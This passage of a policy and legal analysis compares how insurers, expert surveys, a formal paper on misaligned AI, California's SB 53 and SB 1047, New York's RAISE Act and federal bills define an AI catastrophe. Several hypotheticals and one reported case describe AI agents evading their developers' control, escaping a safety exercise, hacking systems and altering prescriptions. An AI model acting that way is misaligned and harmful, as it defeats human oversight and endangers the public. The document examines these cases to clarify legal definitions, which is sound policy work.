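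Insurers measure severity by how much money must be paid out. When Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, it had to decide how large a loss private companies could bear. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and that after an attack each of them pays claims up to a deductible based on its premiums. In cases of extreme damage, the federal government pays most of the rest. Since 2020 this support has begun only when the industry's insured losses from attacks exceed $200 million in a year, and it has stopped at $100 billion.

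These figures determine who pays, but they are a poor guide to how many people suffer. An attack on a district with few insured businesses could kill thousands and lead to only small insurance claims.

Carpenter and colleagues are interested in the scheme's annual exercise, which the Treasury began in 2016. Officials describe a hypothetical attack, and insurers estimate what it would cost. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware against a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore service. Insurers also consider economic effects and disability claims. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion, more than twice the $100 billion limit.

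Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI disasters. Insurers normally estimate risk from past losses, but there have been too few from AI to do this. The same was true of terrorism in 2001, when many people considered it uninsurable. The existing programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper behind the proposal, argues that the main obstacle is that analysts cannot assign probabilities to catastrophes they have not thought of, and people tend to imagine only what has already happened. Inventing scenarios would at least give analysts more catastrophes to assess.

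Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes could be much larger than terrorist attacks, and that one might set off others. Their claim that underwriting would play down the least plausible scenarios is also doubtful, because the insurers take each scenario as given and estimate its cost. They could produce a precise figure for a far-fetched scenario without assessing how likely it is. The estimates could still help a legislator choose a threshold. If insurers found that a week without a large cloud provider would cost $30 billion, for example, a $1 billion threshold would clearly also cover much smaller failures.

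Insurers can also define a catastrophe by its type. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on how insurers could cover AI, has a separate category of catastrophic cover for frontier AI, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control over AI systems, and "critical infrastructure collapse". Someone would still have to decide how much of a grid must fail to count as a collapse.

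### A survey of 272 experts

The choice of scale also affects what experts appear to believe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

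For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in financial losses. "Severe" went up to 1 million deaths, or covered losses of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The two thresholds in California's SB 53 fall at different levels of this scale, since 50 deaths would be substantial and $1 billion would be severe.

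The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carried on as they were, and the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21% for the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. In the second, governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and both of these estimates fell to 12%. The averages for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

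These estimates are very high, partly because of how catastrophe was defined. Saeri and colleagues compare them with forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of those tournaments counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 800 million people. The estimates are probably also higher because Saeri and colleagues consulted specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts. Earlier research found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

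The 21% chance of catastrophe on this scale also covers events that kill far fewer than a million people, because $100 billion in financial losses is enough on its own. That threshold is much easier to reach than a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, for instance because money is easy to quantify. They also suspect that the criteria are not equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

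They warn that small changes in these criteria could move individual risks across the 10% mark. In pilot testing, the financial threshold for a catastrophe was $10 billion, but they raised it to $100 billion because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell into neither level. The 21% would be the wrong figure to cite in support of a law with a threshold of 50 deaths, or as the chance of losing a tenth of humanity.

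### The thresholds side by side

From the lowest figures in the table to extinction, the number of deaths rises by a factor of more than 100 million.

| Source | Term defined | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese proposal for AI emergencies | AI catastrophe | At least dozens of casualties | Billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage |
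| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Catastrophic risk | Several million, for example | No figure |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | Global catastrophic risk | 10,000 is too few; 10 million is enough | $10 billion is too little; $10 trillion is enough |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About a tenth of humanity, or 800 million | No figure |
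| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Existential risk | Human extinction | Not applicable |

When a definition sets thresholds for both deaths and financial damage, dividing the damage figure by the number of deaths gives an implied exchange rate. The rate is $1 million per death at both ends of Bostrom and Cirkovic's range, $20 million in SB 53, and $100,000 on Saeri and colleagues' Delphi scale. None of these sources presents its figures as a price for a life, but the ratio determines which kind of harm is likely to reach the threshold first. A deadly attack will often meet SB 53's threshold for deaths before its threshold for damage, while on the Delphi scale it will usually meet the damage threshold first.

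### Comparing the outcome with no AI agent

All of these thresholds count harm without comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make that comparison part of the definition. They wrote it for theoretical work on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend. They imagine a designer who has preferences about how the world develops and can either deploy an AI agent or leave things as they are. The definition uses three quantities.

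- V is the expected value of what happens if the designer deploys the agent, judged by the designer's preferences.
- V<sub>0</sub>, the baseline value, is the expected value if no agent is deployed.
- V<sub>⊥</sub>, the orthogonal value, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want.

If V is below V<sub>0</sub>, the agent has made things worse. But a robot that knocks over a vase also makes things worse, so the definition needs a measure of degree. Slightly rearranged, it counts performance as "η-catastrophic" if

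V ≤ V<sub>0</sub> − η (V<sub>0</sub> − V<sub>⊥</sub>)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the agent has wiped out all the value that separates the world as people have shaped it from a world indifferent to them. At η = 0.5 it has wiped out half.

The unusual part is the orthogonal value, which is formally the value of a course of events that is independent of the designer's preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. Marklund and colleagues use it instead of the worst possible outcome because only a malicious agent would aim for the worst, and they are concerned with agents that cause disasters as a by-product. People who clear a rainforest, for example, do terrible harm to the animals in it, but less than if they set out to torture them.

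They illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose someone has spent a long time building a city. A program that fills the game world with random blocks needs about a dozen symbols, and the result will almost certainly contain no buildings or parks. A program that produces a good city needs far more symbols because it has to describe the city. So does a program that produces a city the designer would hate, such as one made of giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore much lower than the value of the city and much higher than the worst case.

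In a simpler example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, and the designer wants to be near one square and far from another. The orthogonal value is exactly 0. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the further progress they would make by themselves. Performance is therefore 0.5-catastrophic if its value is 3.9 or less.

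The formula closely resembles Greaves's definition of an existential catastrophe, with an indifferent world in place of extinction. It does not require the loss to be permanent, and it gives less weight to later rewards. Somebody still has to choose η and put a value on everything people care about. The result also depends on the size of the environment. A long power cut might undo a noticeable share of what people have built if the environment is one city, but only a tiny share if it is the whole world.

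The comparison with no deployment would suit a regulator deciding whether to block a model, because that decision depends on what releasing the model would change. However, the definition offsets harms with benefits and averages over all possible outcomes. Suppose an agent in the grid example has a 99% chance of raising the value to 8 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0. The expected value is 7.92, slightly above the baseline of 7.8, so by this definition the agent's performance is not even harmful. A law on catastrophic risk would have to be written differently, because its purpose is to make developers address that 1% chance.

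## Catastrophic risk in American frontier AI laws and bills

California's SB 53 does not let a developer offset a model's dangers with its benefits. A model that carries a foreseeable and material risk of helping someone kill 60 people with a biological weapon poses a catastrophic risk under the law, even if it would probably also help cure several diseases. The definition is otherwise narrow, because the harm has to come from a single incident and in one of three ways. Legislators settled on these limits over about eighteen months of argument, first about SB 1047 and then about SB 53, and New York adopted the resulting definition in March 2026.

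### The wording of SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the enacted text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the required scale. "Storage" covers a case in which thieves steal a model from a developer's poorly secured server and use it to build a weapon. "Use" covers models that a company runs only for its own staff. "Deployment" means making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so a developer that publishes a model's parameters has to consider what other people might foreseeably turn it into. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that trade groups wanted the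 law to exempt developers from responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the enacted text has no such exemption.

The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In negligence law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it, so the word probably excludes dangers that nobody could have expected. "Material" presumably excludes only negligible risks. The wording is still vague. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the standard "lacks clear and objective thresholds", in a letter quoted in a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Parts of the letter seem to concern another bill, since it quotes the words "materially likely", which are not in the definition, and criticises a $100 million threshold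 for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

Vagueness is less harmful here than it would be in a criminal law. A large developer sets its own capability thresholds in its published framework. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that openly treats a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster as immaterial would therefore probably not be fined, at least if other experts would find its view reasonable.

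Serious injuries count as much as deaths, so an attack that blinded 51 people and killed no one would be severe enough. "Property" includes intangible property, such as trade secrets, but a fall in share value does not count. All the harm must arise from a "single incident" that involves a frontier model doing at least one of the following.

- Weapons: the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
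- Unsupervised attacks and crimes: with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- Loss of control: the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The list closely matches the Legislature's stated concerns about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The weapons item applies with or without human supervision, so the risk still counts if a terrorist directs a model through every step of making a nerve agent.

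### Deaths outside the listed routes

A foreseeable risk of 200 deaths may not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Suppose that hospitals let a model set drug doses without anyone checking them, the developer knows that the model sometimes makes a dangerous error, and 200 patients die in one afternoon. Nobody has built a weapon or attacked a computer, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. The risk would then qualify only if the model's conduct would be one of the crimes SB 53 lists if a human had done the same. Murder in California requires malice, and a doctor who made an honest mistake would not be guilty of it. Gross carelessness might amount to manslaughter, but SB 53 does not list manslaughter.

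Arson is missing too. An unsupervised model could use a fleet of drones to start a wildfire that destroyed $2 billion worth of homes. If everyone escaped, the fire would be hard to classify as murder, assault, extortion or theft. The example is far-fetched, but the omission is strange for California, where wildfires are common.

The comparison with a human criminal is also hard to apply because whether a killing is murder depends partly on the killer's state of mind, and the Act has no rule for attributing a state of mind to a model. A court could infer intent from the model's plans or written reasoning, or it could look only at outward conduct, in which case the same overdose could be either murder or an accident.

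The loss-of-control route could cover some of these cases, because it requires neither a crime nor a lack of supervision. If the hospital had told the dosing model to stop and it had found a way to continue, the deaths would probably count. The Act does not specify how much evasion is enough. An agent that copies itself to a server its developer cannot reach has clearly evaded control, but it is less clear whether an agent has evaded control if it continues for a minute after a user tells it to stop. The OpenAI agents that escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face evaded control on any ordinary reading.

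The weapons route also has a gap. If a model helped someone kill more than 50 people in a crude chemical attack, but gave only advice that any chemistry student could have given, its help might not count as expert-level.

### Public information and other exclusions

SB 53 excludes some risks that meet all of these conditions. A risk from information in a model's output does not count if people can already get the information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. "Foundation model" is the Act's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data.

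Whether the exclusion applies depends on what counts as similar. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasts a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that combines such information and guides the user in making a new pathogen. The exclusion probably would not apply to the model's guidance, because the guidance itself would not be in a library even if every fact in it were.

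SB 1047 had a similar exclusion. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it applied if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from sources other than a model the bill covered. Those sources would have included a small model that anyone could download. SB 53, by contrast, does not count information as public if it is available only from other foundation models. Without this rule, one careless release could allow every other developer to disregard the same information. But the rule may also require a developer to guard against giving answers that people can easily get from a rival's model.

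SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the American military used a frontier model in a lawful operation that killed more than 50 people, the developer would not have to treat this as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments. People may well disagree about whether an activity was lawful in the cases that matter most.

Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. The only difference is that the main definition requires it from the developer's actions rather than from the model.

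### SB 1047 and harms of "comparable severity"

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 was much stricter, because it would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm".

An early version of SB 1047 used the term "hazardous capability". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a model had such a capability if people could use it to enable certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same amount of damage from a model autonomously doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, and other threats of comparable severity. The committee described the level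 of "potential carnage" required as substantial. The developer also had to count capabilities that would appear only after outside experts modified the model.

In the final version, which AGORA reproduces, "critical harm" replaced "hazardous capability", and mass casualties became an alternative to the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and criminal conduct. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a developer would have had to guess whether 20 deaths were enough. Its comparison with crimes was much broader than the one in SB 53, covering any crime in the California Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if the model acted with limited human oversight. Manslaughter and arson could qualify, and so might the dosing model's conduct.

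SB 1047 also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to those it listed. Such a clause can help because nobody can list every way a new technology might kill people, and developers may ignore any harm that a closed list leaves out. But the bill would have required a developer to decide before release whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of any harm comparable to that from a weapon of mass destruction. It is hard to see how a company could have been confident of its answer, or how a court could have checked it.

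California therefore used its vaguest definition for its strictest duty, and later wrote a much clearer one for a much lighter duty. This seems backwards, since a ban on release needs the more precise definition.

In the veto message quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticise the definition of critical harm, so the veto does not explain why Wiener dropped the clause. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which recommended that legislators focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines.

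The committee's analyses of SB 53 present the new definition as an application of marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it. This idea fits the requirement of expert-level assistance and the exclusion for public information, since both concern what the model adds. It is less helpful for choosing a severity threshold, because a legislator who knows the marginal risk must still decide whether to set the threshold at 50 deaths, 100 or 1,000.

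### From 100 people to 50

SB 53 also went through several definitions. An early version referred to "critical risk". By 8 July 2025 the bill used "catastrophic risk", with a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, twice the financial figure in SB 1047.

The number fell to 50 in amendments that Wiener accepted for a committee hearing on 16 July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained many of those amendments at length. For example, it said that a revenue threshold would avoid burdening smaller startups, and that a 24-hour deadline was needed because the authorities might have to respond quickly to an imminent threat. It gave no reason for halving the number of victims from 100 to 50. That change is substantive, but it appears only in the marked-up text of the bill, under amendments that the committee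 describes as "clarifying, technical, and cleanup".

In a passage of the same document that still referred to the old number of 100 people, the committee wrote approvingly that the "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". Its September analysis repeats much of that passage with 50 in place of 100, but without the remark about a high threshold.

Other changes have a clearer origin. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade organisations argued that the definition was too broad. The draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". They said this wording was contradictory and was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". They suggested excluding blackmail, theft by deception, "federation operation" (presumably federal operations), publicly available data, non-material contributions and cyber threats.

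The enacted definition reflects about half of the requested changes. It refers only to a single incident and excludes lawful federal activity, public information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It still covers extortion, theft by false pretence and cyberattacks. The draft had included models that merely "assist" in a cyberattack, but the enacted text requires the model to act without meaningful supervision.

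The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these and other changes to a wish to "address opposition concerns". It gives this reason for the package as a whole and does not defend most of the individual changes to the definition. By then the bill also listed fewer crimes. The July draft had included any "serious or violent felony", which in California includes arson. The enacted text instead names four crimes, which makes the definition easier to apply but leaves out arson, and therefore the wildfire.

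The drafters also merged two definitions. The July draft required a catastrophic risk to involve a "dangerous capability", which it defined separately as the capacity to do certain things. The trade groups found the overlapping terms confusing, and the final text lists the conduct directly in the definition of catastrophic risk. The Legislature's findings became more cautious too. The July draft referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, while the enacted version refers to "concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose such risks.

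### A separate definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice. The definition in the Act's employee protections is almost identical to the main one, but refers to foundation models rather than frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models, even though the rest of the Act does not require the company to assess that model.

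In another respect the protection is narrower. The July draft protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Under the enacted text in AGORA, the activities must pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from such a risk, unless the employee is reporting a violation of the Act. An employee who warned that a model might steal $2 billion from banks would be describing a catastrophic risk, but perhaps not a danger to public health or safety. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

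### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The original text used SB 1047's term, "critical harm", and defined it as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition did not list loss of control separately or require the harm to come from a single incident.

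Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in March 2026 California's definition replaced the original one. Hochul said the law built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the leading technology states. A common benchmark is a good reason for two states to use the same definition, but it would have been an equally good reason for California to raise its figure from 50 to 100. Both states now use 50, and the committee that introduced that figure did not explain it.

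New York's law is narrower than its original text for some risks, despite the lower death threshold. The original, like SB 1047, included a general class of crimes, so it could have covered the dosing model if the model's conduct amounted to gross negligence. California's list probably does not cover that model, even with four times the necessary number of deaths. However, the new definition covers a model that evades its developer's control without doing anything criminal, which the original did not.

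| Text | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Financial damage | Events that count together | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (2024, vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, except for weapons | One cyberattack or a series; no rule for other harms | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; a general class of crimes; comparable harms |
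| RAISE Act, as first passed (June 2025) | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No rule | Weapons; a general class of crimes |
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Weapons; cyberattacks, including assistance; extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies; loss of control |
| SB 53 as enacted (September 2025), and the RAISE Act from March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks; murder, assault, extortion and theft without supervision; loss of control |

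Illinois's SB 315 raises the question of whether a third state should adopt a common definition. Uniform wording spares developers from assessing the same model against several definitions, and decisions by one state's courts can guide the others. But a state that copies California's list of crimes also copies its gaps, and each state will find the list harder to change as more states use it.

### Federal proposals

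In June 2026, the draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill, dropped the words "single incident". Suppose a model, acting unsupervised, steals $10 million from each of 150 companies over a year. No single theft comes near $1 billion, so California's definition covers the risk only if a court treats all 150 thefts as one incident. Without the words "single incident", the developer would have to consider the total of $1.5 billion.

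This goes further than the "scheme, or course of conduct" wording that California removed. Under that wording, the 150 thefts would have counted together, but crimes by strangers who used the same model would not. Without a rule for which events belong together, someone could add up every death to which a popular model contributed over several years, and the total might pass 50 without any event that most people would call a catastrophe. But a model that contributes to hundreds of separate deaths is a serious problem, and the single-incident rule allows a developer to leave those deaths out of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

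Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed in July 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could displace California's definition. Even without preemption, the state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's. The federal standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and the rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate "the catastrophic risk". If a federal rule started at 1,000 deaths, for example, the office could hardly call it equivalent to California's, which starts at 51.

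### Who may update the definitions

Legislators expected some of these definitions to become outdated quickly. From 2027, SB 1047 would have allowed a state agency to change the computation threshold that brought a model under the law. An earlier version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gave this power to a new Frontier Model Division, and the final version gave it to the Government Operations Agency. The definition of critical harm had a more modest update mechanism, an annual inflation adjustment to its $500 million figure. The clause on comparable harms also made updates less urgent because it could cover a new kind of disaster without amendment.

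The July draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to redefine a "large developer" by regulation. If smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, turned out to pose substantial catastrophic risks, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal and could not extend the law to them without it. The trade groups objected that an official without technical expertise should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law. They also thought the power was misdirected because it concerned the size of developers and not the danger of their models.

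In the enacted version, only the Legislature can change a definition. The California Department of Technology must make recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the text in AGORA, these cover the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether companies could tell before training a model that the law would apply to them, how simple this would be to determine, and whether outsiders could verify it. It must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as the Act's purposes allow.

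"Catastrophic risk" is not among the three terms, so the department can advise the Legislature every year on which companies the law should cover, but has no duty to examine whether the law covers the right disasters. This makes some sense, because the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model may fall within months, while 50 deaths are as serious as they were in 2025. How many deaths make a catastrophe is also a political judgement that elected legislators should make.

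The list of routes is more likely to become outdated. It reflects what worried legislators in 2025, and AI systems may kill people in other ways. SB 53 has no clause for comparable harms, so California would need a new statute to cover them, and New York would need its own. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's adjustment for inflation, so the real value of its $1 billion threshold will fall as prices rise. If prices rise by 3% a year, the threshold will be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, and the law will cover somewhat smaller disasters than it does now.

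## How deaths, damage and causes are counted

SB 53 puts 51 deaths on the same level as slightly more than $1 billion in property damage. American regulators often have to compare deaths with money when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

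### Fifty deaths in dollars

At the Department's value of $14.2 million per death, 50 deaths come to $710 million, and it would take about 70 to equal SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage. SB 53 therefore gives somewhat more weight to lives, relative to property, than the Department does. The July 2025 draft, with its threshold of 100 people, gave them less, since 100 deaths come to $1.42 billion. The committee never explained the number 50, but it is surprisingly close to the 70 that the Department's value implies.

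The Department's figure for each death rises with prices and real incomes, and has grown by about 3.5% a year from $9.1 million in 2012. If it keeps growing at that pace, it will reach $20 million in about ten years, and 50 deaths will then be valued at $1 billion, the same as the property threshold. After that, the property threshold will be the lower of the two.

The official values are disputed. A Federal Register notice (2026) cites comments from 2023 on the Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposal to double the value for children. The economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the Commission's approach. At the doubled value, the deaths of 36 children would exceed $1 billion. SB 53 avoids this dispute by counting people, regardless of age.

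But SB 53's threshold also counts a serious injury the same as a death. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, values injuries as fractions of a statistical life. The table applies the fractions in the FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) to 51 people, the smallest number that meets the threshold. It leaves out medical bills and lost wages, which the agency adds separately.

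| What happens to each of 51 people | Fraction of a statistical life | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | $724 million |
| Critical injury | 0.593 | $429 million |
| Severe injury | 0.266 | $193 million |
| Serious injury | 0.105 | $76 million |

So the harm that meets the threshold can vary by a factor of almost ten. It could vary even more, because SB 53 does not define "serious injury". California's law on battery counts a concussion or a broken bone as a "serious bodily injury", and a court might borrow that definition. If it did, an unsupervised cyberattack on traffic lights that left 51 people with broken arms would be severe enough to meet the threshold.

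There is a case for counting injuries this way. Whether an injured person dies depends partly on luck and on the nearest hospital, and a developer assessing a model before release can't predict either. Including some lesser disasters also does little harm when the main duty is to assess a risk and publish a summary. A law that used the same definition to ban models would need to give injuries less weight, or count only permanent ones.

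The two thresholds are also applied separately, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million worth of property would meet neither, although the total harm would be almost $1.5 billion, valuing lives at the Department's figure. Anterola and colleagues recommend expected harm as the basic measure for company thresholds, and a definition based on a single measure could include such an attack. Legislators would then have to write a dollar value for a life into the statute, and few would want to defend it.

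### Property damage and lost business

Suppose an unsupervised model attacks a port's computers and closes the port for three weeks. The attack wrecks $100 million of cranes, and $200 million of food rots. Companies that depend on the port lose $2 billion in sales and production. SB 53 refers to "damage to, or loss of, property", and only the cranes and the food clearly qualify, because the lost sales were money that companies expected to earn but did not yet own.

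California's courts make a similar distinction in negligence cases. After a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, local businesses sued for the income they lost when residents moved away. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected their claim because the losses were purely economic. The ruling makes a broad reading of "property" in SB 53 less likely, though it does not settle how a court would read the law.

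Earlier texts were broader. The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), referred to "$500,000,000 of damage". Another part of the same definition uses "property damage, or property loss", so "damage" alone was probably meant to cover more. The port attack could have been a critical harm under SB 1047. SB 53's July draft and New York's original RAISE Act used "damage to rights in money or property" or nearly the same words, which might include unpaid debts but would not clearly include lost sales.

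The $1 billion figure has a precedent, though for a different kind of loss. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a 2011 assessment in which the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set thresholds for events of national importance. The threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion in economic losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. An attack that corrupted thousands of companies' records and cost them $2 billion in lost business would meet it. Under SB 53, the same attack would qualify only if the records themselves were property worth more than $1 billion.

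That could happen, because the Act includes intangible property, but such property is hard to value. If a model steals chip designs that cost $3 billion to develop, the owner still has the designs and has lost only their secrecy. Investors would quickly price that loss by selling the company's shares. The Act does not count a fall in the value of equity as damage, so a court could not use this price directly. The exclusion is reasonable in principle, because share prices can fall in a panic and recover within days, and counting both the stolen designs and the fall in share value would count much of the same harm twice. But the court would have to value the secret in some other way.

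### Ten frauds and a death a day

Suppose a model working without supervision commits ten frauds of $150 million each, for a total of $1.5 billion. If the statute had no phrase about incidents, the ten would count together and exceed the threshold. Under the July draft's "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", they would count together if they were linked. The enacted law requires a "single incident" but does not define the term, so whether the frauds count together depends on how they are linked.

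If the model found one flaw in a payment system and used it against ten banks in a single night, a court would probably see one incident. If it invented ten different deceptions and used them on ten companies over a year, there would be ten incidents, none of them near $1 billion. It is harder to say how many incidents there would be if the model used one flaw against a different bank each month.

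Insurers face the same problem because many policies limit the payout per claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such a limit applies to a single underlying error or wrongful act. If a data breach at a technology company affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits, an insurer whose policy has a $5 million limit pays at most $5 million in total. Under this rule, the monthly thefts would be one incident because they all exploit the same flaw.

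But people can describe a cause narrowly or broadly. The cause of the thefts might be the flaw, the model's plan, or the developer's decision to release a model that could commit fraud. If the cause is the decision to release the model, everything harmful that the model ever does is one incident. Courts have struggled with this question when billions of dollars depended on it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one jury found that the destruction of the World Trade Center's twin towers was one occurrence under some of the insurance policies, and another jury found that it was two under others.

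Under SB 53, the developer makes the first assessment itself, and it benefits from splitting one loss into many. It could, for instance, analyse fraud against each bank as a separate scenario and find that none reaches $1 billion. An insurer with a limit per claim has the opposite incentive, because it pays less when many losses are treated as one.

A slow series of deaths raises the same question. For example, a model might evade its developer's control, get into a hospital group's computers and alter prescriptions so that one patient dies each day for a year. Without the words "single incident" in the Act, the total would pass 50 on the 51st day. With them, either the escape is the incident and all 365 deaths arise from it, or each altered prescription is a separate incident with one death. The first reading seems to fit the wording better, because the Act refers to harm "arising from"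 an incident in which a model does one of the listed things, and evading control is one of them.

If the model had not escaped control, the deaths could still qualify through an unsupervised cyberattack, and a single break-in again looks like one incident. If the hospitals had given the model access themselves, there might be no cyberattack. The deaths would then have to qualify as murder or assault, and 365 murders look much more like 365 incidents. Spreading deaths over time does not by itself make them separate incidents. If someone releases a virus once and it kills one person a day, that is a single incident, however long the outbreak lasts.

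SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by covering a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. A legislature could go further and count together all incidents within a year with a common cause, such as the same flaw or the same escaped model. That would include the monthly thefts and the altered prescriptions but exclude unrelated crimes committed with the same model.

### Material contribution

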